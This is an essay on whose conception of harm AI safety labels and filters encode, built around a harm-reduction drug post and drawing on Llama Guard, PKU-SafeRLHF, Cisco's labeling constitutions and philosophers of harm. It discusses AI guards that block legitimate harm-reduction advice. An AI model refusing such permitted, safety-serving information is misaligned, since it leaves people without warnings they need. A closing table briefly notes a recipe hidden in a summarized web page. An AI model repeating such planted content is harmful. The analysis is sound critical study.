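# Whose Conception of Harm Is Encoded When AI Models Label Safety Data

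## Safety labels and the models that write them

A safety label classifies a piece of text, usually as "safe" or "unsafe", and often gives a category such as violence or drugs. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need many of these labels to train filters, which are classifiers that label new text in the same way. Some filters remove pages from the training text for future models. Others screen users' questions to a chatbot and its answers. Developers also score models by counting how many of their answers are labeled "unsafe". Paid workers used to write nearly all of these labels, but language models now write many of them. A language model used this way is called a labeling model.

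Every labeler, human or machine, needs a standard for what counts as harm, and these standards differ. Suppose a labeler has to mark a post on a drug forum as safe or unsafe. The writer reports that double-strength MDMA tablets are going around and advises readers who cannot get theirs tested to take less than usual, avoid mixing it with alcohol or opioids, and keep a friend nearby. The writer does not tell anyone to stop using drugs.

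### One post under two definitions

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a guard, meaning a filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a chat system. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the filter a definition that rules out statements that "could help people" illegally consume controlled substances. On a plain reading, the forum post is harmful, because a reader who follows its advice takes an illegal drug with its help, even if more safely than before. The wording for a later version is hardly more permissive. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page gives "creating or using regulated substances" as an example of drug crime.

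Health services define harm differently. HealthLink BC, a public health information service in British Columbia, lists information on safer ways to use substances among the services that prevent harm. By that standard, the post belongs in the same category as needle programs and campaigns against impaired driving. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (Gomes and Sultan, 2024) defines this approach, known as harm reduction, as a pragmatic set of strategies for reducing the harms associated with drug use, including support for people who go on using. Llama Guard's definition counts the drug use itself as the harm, whereas HealthLink BC's counts the overdose, infection, criminal record or stigma that can follow from it.

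Social media platforms have removed real posts much like this one. The Australian Injecting & Illicit Drug Users League (AIVL) lists several in *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok* (2026). In one case, Meta took down a warning about strong MDMA and nitazenes, a family of very potent synthetic opioids, three days before a festival in Canberra, and then rejected the appeal. AIVL blames automated moderation, which it says cannot tell drug promotion from health advice. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the removals, because AIVL is a campaigning body that sees the platforms only from outside, and Gomes and Sultan concede that outsiders can rarely establish why a platform acted.

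Moderators of drug forums also remove some posts. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed Reddit moderators for *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*. These moderators delete requests for a dealer but want to keep accounts of past drug use. One forum had come to regard the use of diphenhydramine, an allergy medicine that children can easily get, as contrary to harm reduction. One moderator used to delete posts by people who mix opioids with benzodiazepines but now sometimes leaves them up, reasoning that a thread full of warnings might persuade the writer better than a removal notice.

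A harm boundary is the line that a person, a labeling model or a filter draws between texts it calls harmful and texts it does not. The moderators' boundary divides posts about drugs by their purpose and by how other members are likely to answer them. A keyword rule cannot capture either.

### From the definition to the filter

The forum post reaches a filter by a series of steps, and somebody makes a choice at each of them.

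Safety labeling begins with a written definition of what counts as harmful, which can be one sentence or hundreds of lines. Most definitions include a taxonomy, a list of harm categories that labelers assign. The taxonomy Inan and colleagues wrote for Llama Guard has six categories. They treat the guidelines that fix "where the line is drawn" as a separate component, because category names alone leave much undecided, and they point out that two policies can differ even when their taxonomies match.

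Someone then turns the definition into a prompt, the instructions that a labeling model receives along with the text. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large open dataset of labeled questions and answers, includes its prompt for harm categories. The prompt gives the model the role of a security specialist, lists 19 categories, and instructs it to judge whether a chatbot's response could lead to a harmful event. The entry for drugs is seven words long and includes the consumption of illegal drugs. A separate instruction classifies a response as unsafe if it could directly or indirectly promote or exacerbate the risk of harm.

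If a chatbot gave the forum advice, these two passages would support different labels. The advice concerns consumption, so it fits the drug entry. But it also lowers the risk of an overdose, so it is hard to see how it exacerbates anything, unless one thinks that safer drugs mean more drug use. The prompt doesn't rank one consideration above the other. The labeling model must still output either 6 for drugs or −1 for safe, and neither number shows whether the case was borderline or obvious.

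Developers next train a filter on thousands of these labels so that it can sort texts no labeler has seen. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used a set of 13,997 prompts and as many responses, training on three quarters of it and keeping the rest for testing. Only 566 of the prompts carried the label for controlled substances. Those labels, together with what the underlying Llama 2 model had already learned, shaped how Llama Guard classifies later conversations about drugs.

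The last step is removal or blocking. If the filter cleans training data, it removes the forum page and others like it, and the next model has less material on avoiding an overdose. If it works as a guard, a user who asks how to take MDMA more safely may get no answer. That is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to handle such questions well, including Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *HRIPBench* tests how well language models provide harm reduction information.

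The flag rate of a labeler or filter is the share of texts it marks as harmful. The people who labeled Llama Guard's data flagged 6,769 of the 13,997 prompts, or 48 percent. The rate is that high because the prompts came from a collection about harmlessness, which contains many requests that an assistant should refuse. A flag rate means little without knowing which texts were checked, and two filters with the same rate may flag quite different texts.

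### From paid raters to labeling models

Llama Guard's labels came from people on Meta's in-house red team, who attack models to find their failures. Crowdworkers labeled many other datasets, including BeaverTails, an earlier project from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF.

For the newer dataset, Ji and colleagues divided the work between people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 read each question and answer and proposed a label with its reasoning. A team of 28 full-time workers saw the proposal beside the text and chose their own label. GPT-4 then checked a fifth of each batch, and the batch went back for relabeling if fewer than 80 percent of the sampled items passed. Human inspectors then checked a tenth of the data that passed, and the researchers did a final random check. The team labeled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs.

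They brought in a model because labeling by crowdworkers alone was slow, costly and hard to scale, even at wages of eight to nine dollars an hour. The workers' labels had also varied a good deal in the past, despite extensive training. GPT-4 became an inspector only after the human inspection team had become the main bottleneck. Another reason to use a model is that it can spare people from reading the abuse, threats and descriptions of violence that fill safety data.

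Ji and colleagues kept people in the process because models at the time often refused to discuss sensitive material, which made them poor labelers on their own. Models now refuse less often, and developers increasingly leave the labeling to them, while people write the definition and check samples. Models also write more of the texts being labeled. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found that language models had generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released from 2023 to 2024. In PKU-SafeRLHF, models wrote about 78 percent of the questions and all of the answers, so GPT-4 was mostly labeling the output of other models.

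### What agreement measures

Teams usually defend their labels by showing that labelers agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts that two labelers label the same way. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are when harmful texts are rare.

Suppose two labelers read the same 1,000 forum posts and each flag 50 as harmful, with 25 posts flagged by both. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither flagged, so their overall agreement is 95 percent. But they agree on only a third of the 75 posts that at least one of them flagged.

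Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two labelers who each flagged 5 percent of posts at random would both flag a given post with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95. The sum is 0.905. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

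A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure on the same scale that also handles more than two labelers and missing labels.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change what a published figure means. Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed 82.3 percent of the time. If that figure described safe-or-unsafe labels and both sides had flagged half the texts, kappa would be about 0.65, which is respectable. If both had flagged one text in ten, they would be expected to agree 82 percent of the time by chance alone, and kappa would be close to zero.

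A high kappa shows that labelers agree, but they may be agreeing on a poor standard. For example, two labelers who strictly apply Llama Guard's definition will both mark the overdose advice unsafe, with a kappa of 1, but a nurse at a drug-checking service would think both of them wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers in charge of PKU-SafeRLHF more often (86.2 percent) than the crowdworkers did (83.8 percent). This is some evidence that a model can follow a research team's standard at least as closely as hired workers can, but it isn't evidence that the standard is good. The judgments of GPT-4 and the crowdworkers also weren't independent, because the workers saw GPT-4's proposal before they decided and GPT-4 inspected the result.

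### Why labelers disagree

Disagreement between labelers can be more informative than agreement if we know its source. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds small, readable models of how each labeler decides, and distinguishes three sources of disagreement. Any of the three can make labelers disagree about the forum advice.

Sometimes a labeler gets the task wrong. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get as high as possible, and the chatbot replies with the advice from the forum. The instructions are to judge only the reply. A labeler who marks the exchange unsafe because of the question has made a mistake, whatever anyone thinks about drugs. Better training and checking should fix this.

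Policy ambiguity is disagreement that arises because the written definition can be read in more than one way, so the remedy is to rewrite the definition. One example is the prompt for the first Llama Guard, shown on Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page. Under its category text, a chatbot should not assist people in consuming controlled substances, but it can discuss their use and give general information, such as what their effects are. Two careful labelers with the same values could disagree about whether "take less if you can't test it" is assistance or general information.

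Value pluralism is the disagreement that remains because labelers hold different views of what is harmful. One labeler may believe that advice on safer use makes drug taking look acceptable and that the only responsible message is to stop. Another may care most about keeping people alive if they are going to take the tablets anyway. They can agree on the facts about the post and the meaning of the definition and still want different labels. More training will not resolve this disagreement, and Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation in such cases about how to accommodate both views.

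Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are hard to separate in practice, because clearing up an ambiguity often means taking a side. If Meta added a line permitting advice on lowering a dose, labelers who had split over the word "assist" would agree, and kappa would rise. A labeler who thinks such advice is harmful would still think so, but would mark the post safe as instructed.

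## What the word "harm" leaves undecided

A company can end an argument between labelers by adding a line to its definition, but in doing so it takes a position on what harm is. Philosophers have argued about this for more than a century and a half. Most of their disputes are about a choice that the writer of a labeling definition also has to make, often in a word or two.

### Mill and the reader's own risk

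In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against a person only "to prevent harm to others". He considered the person's own good a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them.

The forum post looks acceptable by this principle. The people who take the tablets run most of the risk, and the advice lowers it. Mill considers a similar case in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. If an adult in his right mind wants to cross a bridge that may be unsafe, others should warn him and then let him decide, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the danger. Mill likewise accepts warning labels on poisonous drugs, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that they are poisonous. A post about double-strength tablets serves the same purpose as such a label. Mill also holds that people must be free to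 advise whatever others are permitted to do. He hesitates only over advisers who profit from their advice, so he would have found the same post harder to judge if a dealer had written it.

Llama Guard's definition refers to people who "illegally" consume drugs. Mill would not have used legality as the test, because he thought some drug laws were wrong. He objected to the ban on importing opium into China as an infringement of the buyer's liberty.

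Mill's exceptions may still cover some of the forum's readers. He excluded children and people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly, and a labeler cannot see who is reading. Consent also depends on what the reader knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill was mainly concerned with harm that people have not agreed to. A boxer with a broken nose has been harmed but cannot fairly complain. A reader who knows that a tablet is double strength is in roughly the same position, but one who thinks it is an ordinary tablet has not agreed to that risk, so the warning makes consent possible.

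The same article points out that Mill allowed interference on the mere risk of harm and never set a threshold. Presumably a small probability is enough when the possible harm is grave. Llama Guard's definition and the PKU-SafeRLHF prompt both use the word "could", with no threshold either. Almost any text about drugs could contribute to somebody's injury, so each labeler has to decide how likely and how serious the injury must be before the text counts as harmful.

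Mill did not think harm always justifies interference. Winning a job hurts the other applicants, for example, but he would not have banned it. A label of "unsafe" usually combines the judgment that a text does harm with the judgment that a filter should remove it. A labeler who thinks a forum post does a little harm and a lot of good has no way to record that.

### Setbacks, wrongs and offense

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg defined harm more exactly, as a setback to someone's interests. He thought that the criminal law should prohibit only setbacks that also wrong the person, meaning that they violate a right without moral justification. As Marvin Henberg explains in his review *Taming the Beast*, Feinberg rejected suffering as the test of harm because some people suffer from things that others have every right to do, and a person can be harmed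 by losing a good reputation without ever finding out.

Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* distinguishes welfare interests, such as health and sufficient money, which people need whatever their goals are, from long-range aims, such as raising a family. A passing desire for a night out creates neither kind of interest. An overdose clearly sets back a reader's interests, but it is hard to see how the writer of honest, accurate advice has wronged that reader. Someone who sold the reader nitazenes as MDMA would have wronged them. Feinberg's test therefore favors leaving the post alone, while Llama Guard's definition does not. However, he designed the test for deciding whom to punish, and a company might reasonably filter text on weaker grounds than a court needs for a conviction.

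Some labelers will object that the post makes drug taking look normal. They may mean that more people will take drugs, a prediction that evidence could support or weaken. Or they may mean that readers will become worse people, even if they stay healthy and content. Feinberg took this second idea seriously but rejected it. He thought that corrupting someone's character harms them only if they have a stake in being good.

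He did think that it could harm their parents. A loving parent has an interest in the child's welfare for its own sake, so whoever injures the child also injures the parent. Once a definition includes interests like these, hardly any drug use concerns the user alone.

A definition of harm also has to specify whose interests count. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg imagines a man who tortures dogs to death on a remote ranch. Feinberg wanted to count this as harm to the dogs, but he could not count everything that would be harm if done to a human, because people also slaughter animals and make them work. He compromised by recognizing only an animal's interest in freedom from cruel or wanton pain, partly because this left ordinary farming alone. Labelers using a definition that mentions only harm to people would let through a guide to torturing dogs.

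Feinberg distinguished harm from offense, which includes disgust, shock and similar reactions. He would have allowed the law to restrict offensive conduct only if it was likely to offend nearly everyone, because prejudice can make people feel disgust at innocent things. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Mill, he weighed how serious and avoidable the offense was against how much the conduct mattered to the people doing it. The forum post does well on this test, since anyone who dislikes frank talk about drugs can stay off drug forums. If a taxonomy lists sexual content next to violence without specifying whether it is included because it injures or because it offends, labelers have to guess which test applies.

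Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offensive conduct can make people quicker to take offense. He was writing about law, but safety labels might have a similar effect if platforms remove whatever offends and people come to expect that.

### Worse off than what?

Many philosophers define harm by comparison. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) discusses difficulties with the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if that person would have been better off had it not happened. By this definition, the same forum post helps a reader who would otherwise have swallowed a whole tablet and harms a reader who takes the drug only because the advice was reassuring.

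The comparative account has trouble when a second cause would have produced the same result as the first. Suppose someone replies on the thread that the tablets are weak and people should take two. A reader does so and collapses. A friend was about to text the reader the same advice, which would have had the same result. The reader would have been no better off without the reply, so on the comparative account the reply did no harm. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Defenders of a dangerous text use the same reasoning when they point out that anyone can find the information with a search. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman defends a revised version of the account and notes that the problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the notion of harm altogether.

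The comparative account also has difficulty with omissions. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs. Under the comparative account, this is a harm, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to do Robin a favor. *Doing Harm*, a reply to the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, raises several objections to one attempt to fix this problem.

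Whether an omission counts as harm matters in practice because a guard that blocks the advice can leave a user who is about to take a double-strength tablet without a warning. One can see the refusal as withholding a favor or as failing to rescue someone. Feinberg thought that failing to rescue someone from imminent death, when rescue would be easy and safe, harms them, because rescue only brings the victim back to a normal baseline. Henberg worries that a right to rescue could extend to people who endanger themselves and justify forcing drug users into rehabilitation. Most safety definitions cover only what a text might do, so the labels leave out injuries that follow from removing it.

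Other accounts drop the comparison. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, contrasts the view that harm is being worse off with the view that it is being badly off. On Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account, which Rabenberg describes in *Harm*, a harm is a condition that clashes substantially with a person's will. A night of vomiting is then a harm whatever the alternative was, and the high that the reader wanted is probably not.

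### One post and two readers

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) aims to define harm precisely enough for machines such as self-driving cars. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the person, and chooses a default utility as the standard of comparison. It then checks a set of conditions for harm.

1. The outcome is worse than the default.
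2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

An event that meets conditions 1 and 2 harms the person. If it also meets condition 3, it strictly harms them.

"Caused" has a technical sense in condition 2. To test whether an event caused an outcome, one supposes that the event did not happen, and may hold other facts as they actually were. This allows the test to handle pre-emption, where something else would have brought about the same outcome. In one of the paper's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The cannonball did not in fact kill him, because he was already dead. If one holds that fact fixed and supposes that he had no heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

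A reader called Ana has a double-strength tablet. She reads the forum post, takes half and has a rough night, which scores 0.5. Without the post she would have taken the whole tablet and ended up in the hospital, which scores 0. The default is a healthy night, which scores 1. Her rough night scores lower, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 is tested by imagining that the post is gone but Ana still does not take a whole tablet. She then takes nothing and stays well, so the post caused a rough night rather than a healthy one, and condition 2 holds. Condition 3 fails because without the post she would actually have taken the whole tablet and gone to the hospital. The post therefore harmed Ana but did not strictly harm her.

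Ben also takes half a tablet and has a rough night, but he would have stayed sober if the post had not reassured him. All three conditions hold, so the post harmed him in the strict sense.

| Reader | With the post | Without the post | If the default is 1 | If the default is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Half a tablet, rough night (0.5) | Whole tablet, hospital (0) | Harmed, but not strictly | Not harmed |
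| Ben | Half a tablet, rough night (0.5) | No tablet, healthy night (1) | Strictly harmed | Not harmed |

In the last column, the default is instead the night that a person holding an untested tablet could expect. Neither reader has a worse night than that, so by this default the post harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility in choosing a default as a strength. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They give no general method for making the choice and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

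The result for Ana will strike many people as wrong, since the post kept her out of the hospital. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the definition counts too many actions as harmful, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They instead compare an action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient turns out to have a rare allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, even though the prescription left the patient worse off.

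To apply the definition to the forum post, a labeler would need to know who reads it, what each reader would have done otherwise, and how good or bad each result is for that reader. The labeler would also need a default and a list of alternatives. If the alternative is a post that tells readers to throw the tablets away, and Ana would have obeyed it, the actual post strictly harmed her too. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation, but someone still has to decide which ones are.

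Forums have more than one reader, so the labeler must also combine the effects on readers like Ana and readers like Ben. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, is not always appropriate, and they develop a quantitative account in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). The post contains almost none of the information needed to do this, so a labeling model that answers "unsafe" has in effect assumed it.

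### Describing and evaluating at once

Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as good and wrong, from thick ones, such as kind, cruel and courageous. Applying a thick concept involves both evaluation and a good deal of description (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). To call someone cruel is to criticize them and also to say roughly what they are like.

"Harmful" seems to work the same way. Someone who calls the forum post harmful usually means that it leads to injury and that this counts against it. The word is sometimes purely descriptive, as when a photographer says that sunlight is harmful to film, but with people even the description depends on a view of what is good for them. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the comparative account only appears neutral about what makes a life go well. If Ana's rough night included two hours of euphoria, whether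 that raises her score depends on whether chemically induced joy has any value, which is not a medical question.

Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick concept is part of its meaning and whether it can be separated from the description. If it can be separated, a team could ask labelers only descriptive questions, such as whether the text gives a dose, whether the dose is accurate, and whether the text urges anyone to take the drug. The team would then apply its values openly in a separate step. If it can't be separated, labelers need some grasp of the values behind the concept to know which facts are relevant. A list of factual questions would still be useful, but the choice of questions would already reflect those values.

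Machine-learning researchers call the labels they score a system against "ground truth". The term suits a label such as "contains a dog", which almost anyone can check. A harm label also contains an evaluation, so a filter that matches 95 percent of the ground truth has reproduced the evaluation along with the facts. This doesn't make harm labels arbitrary, since it is true that the man on Feinberg's ranch is cruel. Thick concepts interest philosophers partly because such statements seem to combine facts and values. But anyone who calls a set of harm labels the truth needs to justify the values in it.

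### When the concept expands

The meaning of harm also changes over time. In a 2016 paper on what he called "concept creep", Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, argued that psychologists' concepts of harm, including trauma, bullying and prejudice, had spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. Bullying, for example, came to include online messages and acts that happen only once. Haslam worried that this could lead people to treat ordinary experience as illness and to see themselves as victims. He told McBain (2022), in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, that he had not expected the paper to attract so much attention.

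Haslam himself accepted that concepts have to change, often for good reasons. Psychological abuse injured people before psychologists had a term for it, and in cases like that a wider concept corrects an oversight. Evidence of creep also shows only that a word covers more cases than it used to. To show that it covers too many, a researcher needs a view of how many it ought to cover.

The concept of harm can shrink as well as grow. HealthLink BC counts stigma as a drug harm, but not drug use itself. Labels record what the labelers considered harmful at the time, and a filter trained on them will keep applying that concept after people's views have changed.

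### What disagreement shows

Mill remarked that hardly any two countries had the same rules of conduct, though people in each found their own rules self-evident. He blamed custom, class interest and prejudice for much of this variation, and he proposed a principle of his own rather than concluding that no rule was correct. Harm boundaries also vary between countries, and that variation likewise need not mean that no boundary is correct.

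Labelers often disagree even when there is a right answer. Two labelers may differ over the forum post because the definition is ambiguous, or because one believes that such advice attracts new users, which is a question of fact. Disagreement is stronger evidence against a single right answer when it comes from value pluralism. If informed and fair-minded people still disagree, it is less plausible that they are all detecting the same moral fact.

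Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have replies even here. People agree about many cases, such as secretly drugging a stranger's drink. A boundary can be blurred and still exist, like the one between a hill and a mountain. Philosophers also disagree about realism itself, so if disagreement ruled out truth, the skeptic's position couldn't be true either. These replies show that disagreement doesn't rule out moral truth, but they don't show that realism is true.

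Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, such as a community's. On this view, "the post is harmful" is incomplete until someone says by whose standard. Labelers can still make mistakes by misapplying the standard or getting the facts wrong. The main difficulty is that a nurse and a police officer who argue about the post seem to contradict each other, which they would not do if each were only reporting how it rates by a different standard.

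Constructivists hold that the correct boundary of harm is the one people would accept after reasoning under suitable conditions, such as having good information and not knowing whether they or their children use drugs. Disagreement among busy labelers shows little about what people would accept under those conditions, though disagreement that persisted after such reasoning would be a serious problem for the constructivists' view. Critics point out that the result depends on the conditions and that someone has to choose them.

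Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that their labels are correct either. Mill wrote that a preference backed only by similar preferences is "still only many people's liking instead of one". By his reasoning, even perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, could reflect only a shared preference.

If the realists are right that there is exactly one correct harm boundary, asking whose conception of harm a filter encodes might seem as pointless as asking whose arithmetic a calculator uses. This objection has some merit, because a survey cannot move a boundary that exists independently of opinion, and a filter that matched that boundary would be right even if most people disliked the results.

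A filter learns from labels, and people's beliefs about harm shape those labels whether or not the beliefs are true. No one can check a definition of harm the way anyone can check a proof in arithmetic. Feeling certain of a definition is poor evidence for it, because people with opposite rules feel certain too. Knowing who wrote a definition helps to show where its errors are likely to be. For example, a team of security specialists may never have met anyone who tests drug tablets at a festival, and may not think of the overdoses that follow when a filter removes a drug warning.

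A company could arrive at the correct definition of harm and still have no right to impose it on drug users in Canberra or Vancouver who had no say in it. Constructivists who want the people affected to take part in the reasoning would also see leaving them out as a reason to doubt that the definition is correct.

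## How guidelines and prompts move the boundary

Most published taxonomies define each category of harm in a sentence or two, so labelers have to rely heavily on their own judgment. Changing the wording of a definition, or the prompt around it, can change which texts they flag.

### Short definitions and long ones

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) measures how much the choice of definition matters. Both authors work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells guardrails, so their employer benefits if customers trust labels made this way.

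Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Four came from published taxonomies: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate (a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons) and AEGIS (from Nvidia). The fifth was Cisco's paragraph on each category. The sixth was a much longer document they call a constitution, which runs to more than 300 lines for harassment. GPT-5.4 labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, once under each definition. Four people also labeled the conversations using the constitution.

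Any two sets of labels differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. The same model produced all the labels except the human ones, so most of this disagreement must come from the wording of the instructions.

The clauses on drugs show how wording can matter. OpenAI's definition covers advice "on how to commit illicit acts", which seems to include the forum post about double-strength MDMA. AEGIS covers content that assists the use of controlled substances, including alcohol and tobacco, so a tip to drink water between beers would technically qualify too. AILuminate allows a chatbot to give information about drug crimes as long as it does not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them, and the post may or may not do any of these. Cisco's paragraph refers to "illegal substance abuse", and people may disagree about whether taking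 half a tablet with a friend nearby is abuse.

Some of the spread comes from how the taxonomies categorize content rather than from whether they consider it harmful. Cisco treats piracy as a non-violent crime, whereas Llama Guard 3 has a separate category for intellectual property. A question about downloading a film for free can therefore be unsafe under both taxonomies and still count as a disagreement about non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 such cases, which could explain a good part of the difference.

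They also compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), all working from the full constitution. The people disagreed about whether the user intended a non-violent crime in 301.0 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models disagreed in 84.2. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (23.0 against 13.5) and harassment (43.4 against 37.9).

Berlin and Swanda's explanation is that people fall back on intuition because nobody can keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind for every category. Their annotators also tended to file a conversation under only one category when several applied. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag the question about the film. The human disagreements on non-violent crime come to about 118 conversations, and piracy alone may account for most of them. Berlin and Swanda rightly treat this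 as a failure to follow the text. But many people think downloading a film does little harm, and the labels don't show whether an annotator forgot the rule or rejected it.

### Turning disagreements into rules

A constitution contains a definition, a list of required elements, an instruction on how cautious to be in doubtful cases, rulings on neighboring categories, and worked examples. For harassment, the required elements are a real target, hostile personal intent, and behavior such as threats or a sustained campaign. If any of these is missing, the labeler should not flag the text. Cisco's team writes and revises these documents in a loop.

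1. The team merges the texts it already uses: the public description of the category, the reviewers' workbook of past rulings and the prompt in its software. Where they conflict, for example on criticism of a public figure's work, people debate the question and record a ruling.
2. Models from different vendors label a sample of 200 to 300 conversations under the draft.
3. Where the models disagree, an AI agent looks for the passage that allowed both readings and drafts an edit to it.
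4. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit.
5. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the edit settled the case without upsetting others.
6. The team's software rebuilds the labeling prompts, guidelines and customer documentation from the new version.

Berlin and Swanda tested the result on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They drew 1,200 for each category, deliberately including many suspected to be harmful, and weighted the results to match normal traffic. Six models labeled each conversation under Cisco's paragraph and again under the constitution. The largest improvement was on harassing intent, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold reduction. The smallest was on hateful content, where disagreement between Opus and Gemini fell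 from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a change well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Nano, a weaker model, also improved, but it often matched keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed them, such as by treating fictional characters as real targets.

Part of the reduction probably comes from flagging less, since labelers who flag almost nothing will rarely disagree. The constitution limits harassment flags to cases where every element is unambiguously present, and it excludes fiction without a real target and hostility toward the chatbot.

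The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions, despite the additional text. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked, the models cited real but different provisions. A person could choose between those provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the instruction on caution did not settle.

The first version of the harassment constitution shows how labels can be consistent and still look wrong. It clearly excluded political criticism of public figures, so models could have agreed perfectly when applying it. But on HarmBench it missed 26 conversations, 65 percent of those that counted as harassment. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment, and 17 of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. Later patches reduced the share missed to 48 percent.

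The main objection to the method is that it makes labels consistent with whatever its authors decided. Berlin and Swanda are open about this. Their constitutions set out one view in enough detail that any remaining disagreement counts as a gap in the document, not as a legitimate difference between labelers. Such a system would treat a nurse who thinks that dosing advice saves lives as simply having misapplied the text. AI also drafts much of the text, applies it and looks for its faults. If every model labels advice on drug use as encouraging drug use, there will be no disagreement to prompt a revision. Berlin and Swanda concede that models of the same generation may share biases, and that some of the proposed patches mislead the people reviewing them.

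However, someone has to decide these cases under any definition. When the definition is short, a model or a tired annotator decides them without leaving a record. A written ruling on dosing advice would at least give the nurse something to dispute. This would be a stronger defense of Cisco's constitutions if outsiders could read them, but Berlin and Swanda have not released them because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior that people could misuse.

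### Categories with no definition

Some developers have published even less. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies, and found no definition for 26 of them. Half of these belong to WildGuard, an openly available guard, and half to Safe-Child-LLM, a benchmark for chatbots that talk to children. WildGuard's developers must have had some idea of what belonged in its "Illegal Activities" category, since they trained a guard to detect it, but the operators of a drug forum cannot tell from the name alone whether the forum's warnings qualify.

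Egal and Taskin also coded what a labeler has to look at to apply each definition. They found that 104 categories concern the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own condition, with 30 too vague to code. None of the categories covers a child who mentions in passing that somebody is hurting them. When Egal and Taskin sent five messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots, none replied with the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

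The count of 104 depends on some debatable coding. For instance, Egal and Taskin class the categories in Google's ShieldGemma as output, even though ShieldGemma defines them by what "the prompt shall not contain or seek". Coding them differently wouldn't supply the missing category. A filter shouldn't block a child's report of abuse, so a taxonomy of things to block has no label for it.

### The request, the answer or the conversation

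A labeling prompt has to specify which part of an exchange to judge. Llama Guard applies one taxonomy to both sides, and its prompt states whether to assess the user or the chatbot. BeaverTails, which crowdworkers labeled, gives each question-answer pair a single set of labels, which makes it hard to tell a dangerous question with a sensible refusal from an innocent question with a dangerous answer.

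Berlin and Swanda use two labels for each category. Intent records whether someone tries to cause or obtain harm, and content records whether harmful material appears. Labelers decide both after reading the whole conversation, because a user can work up to a harmful request through a series of harmless-looking ones. The four combinations might look like this for drugs:

| Intent | Content | Example |
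|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asks how to make a nitazene, and the chatbot refuses |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a web page, and the summary repeats a recipe hidden in it |
| Yes | Yes | A user asks for the recipe and gets it |
| No | No | A user asks what nitazenes are, and the chatbot explains the danger |

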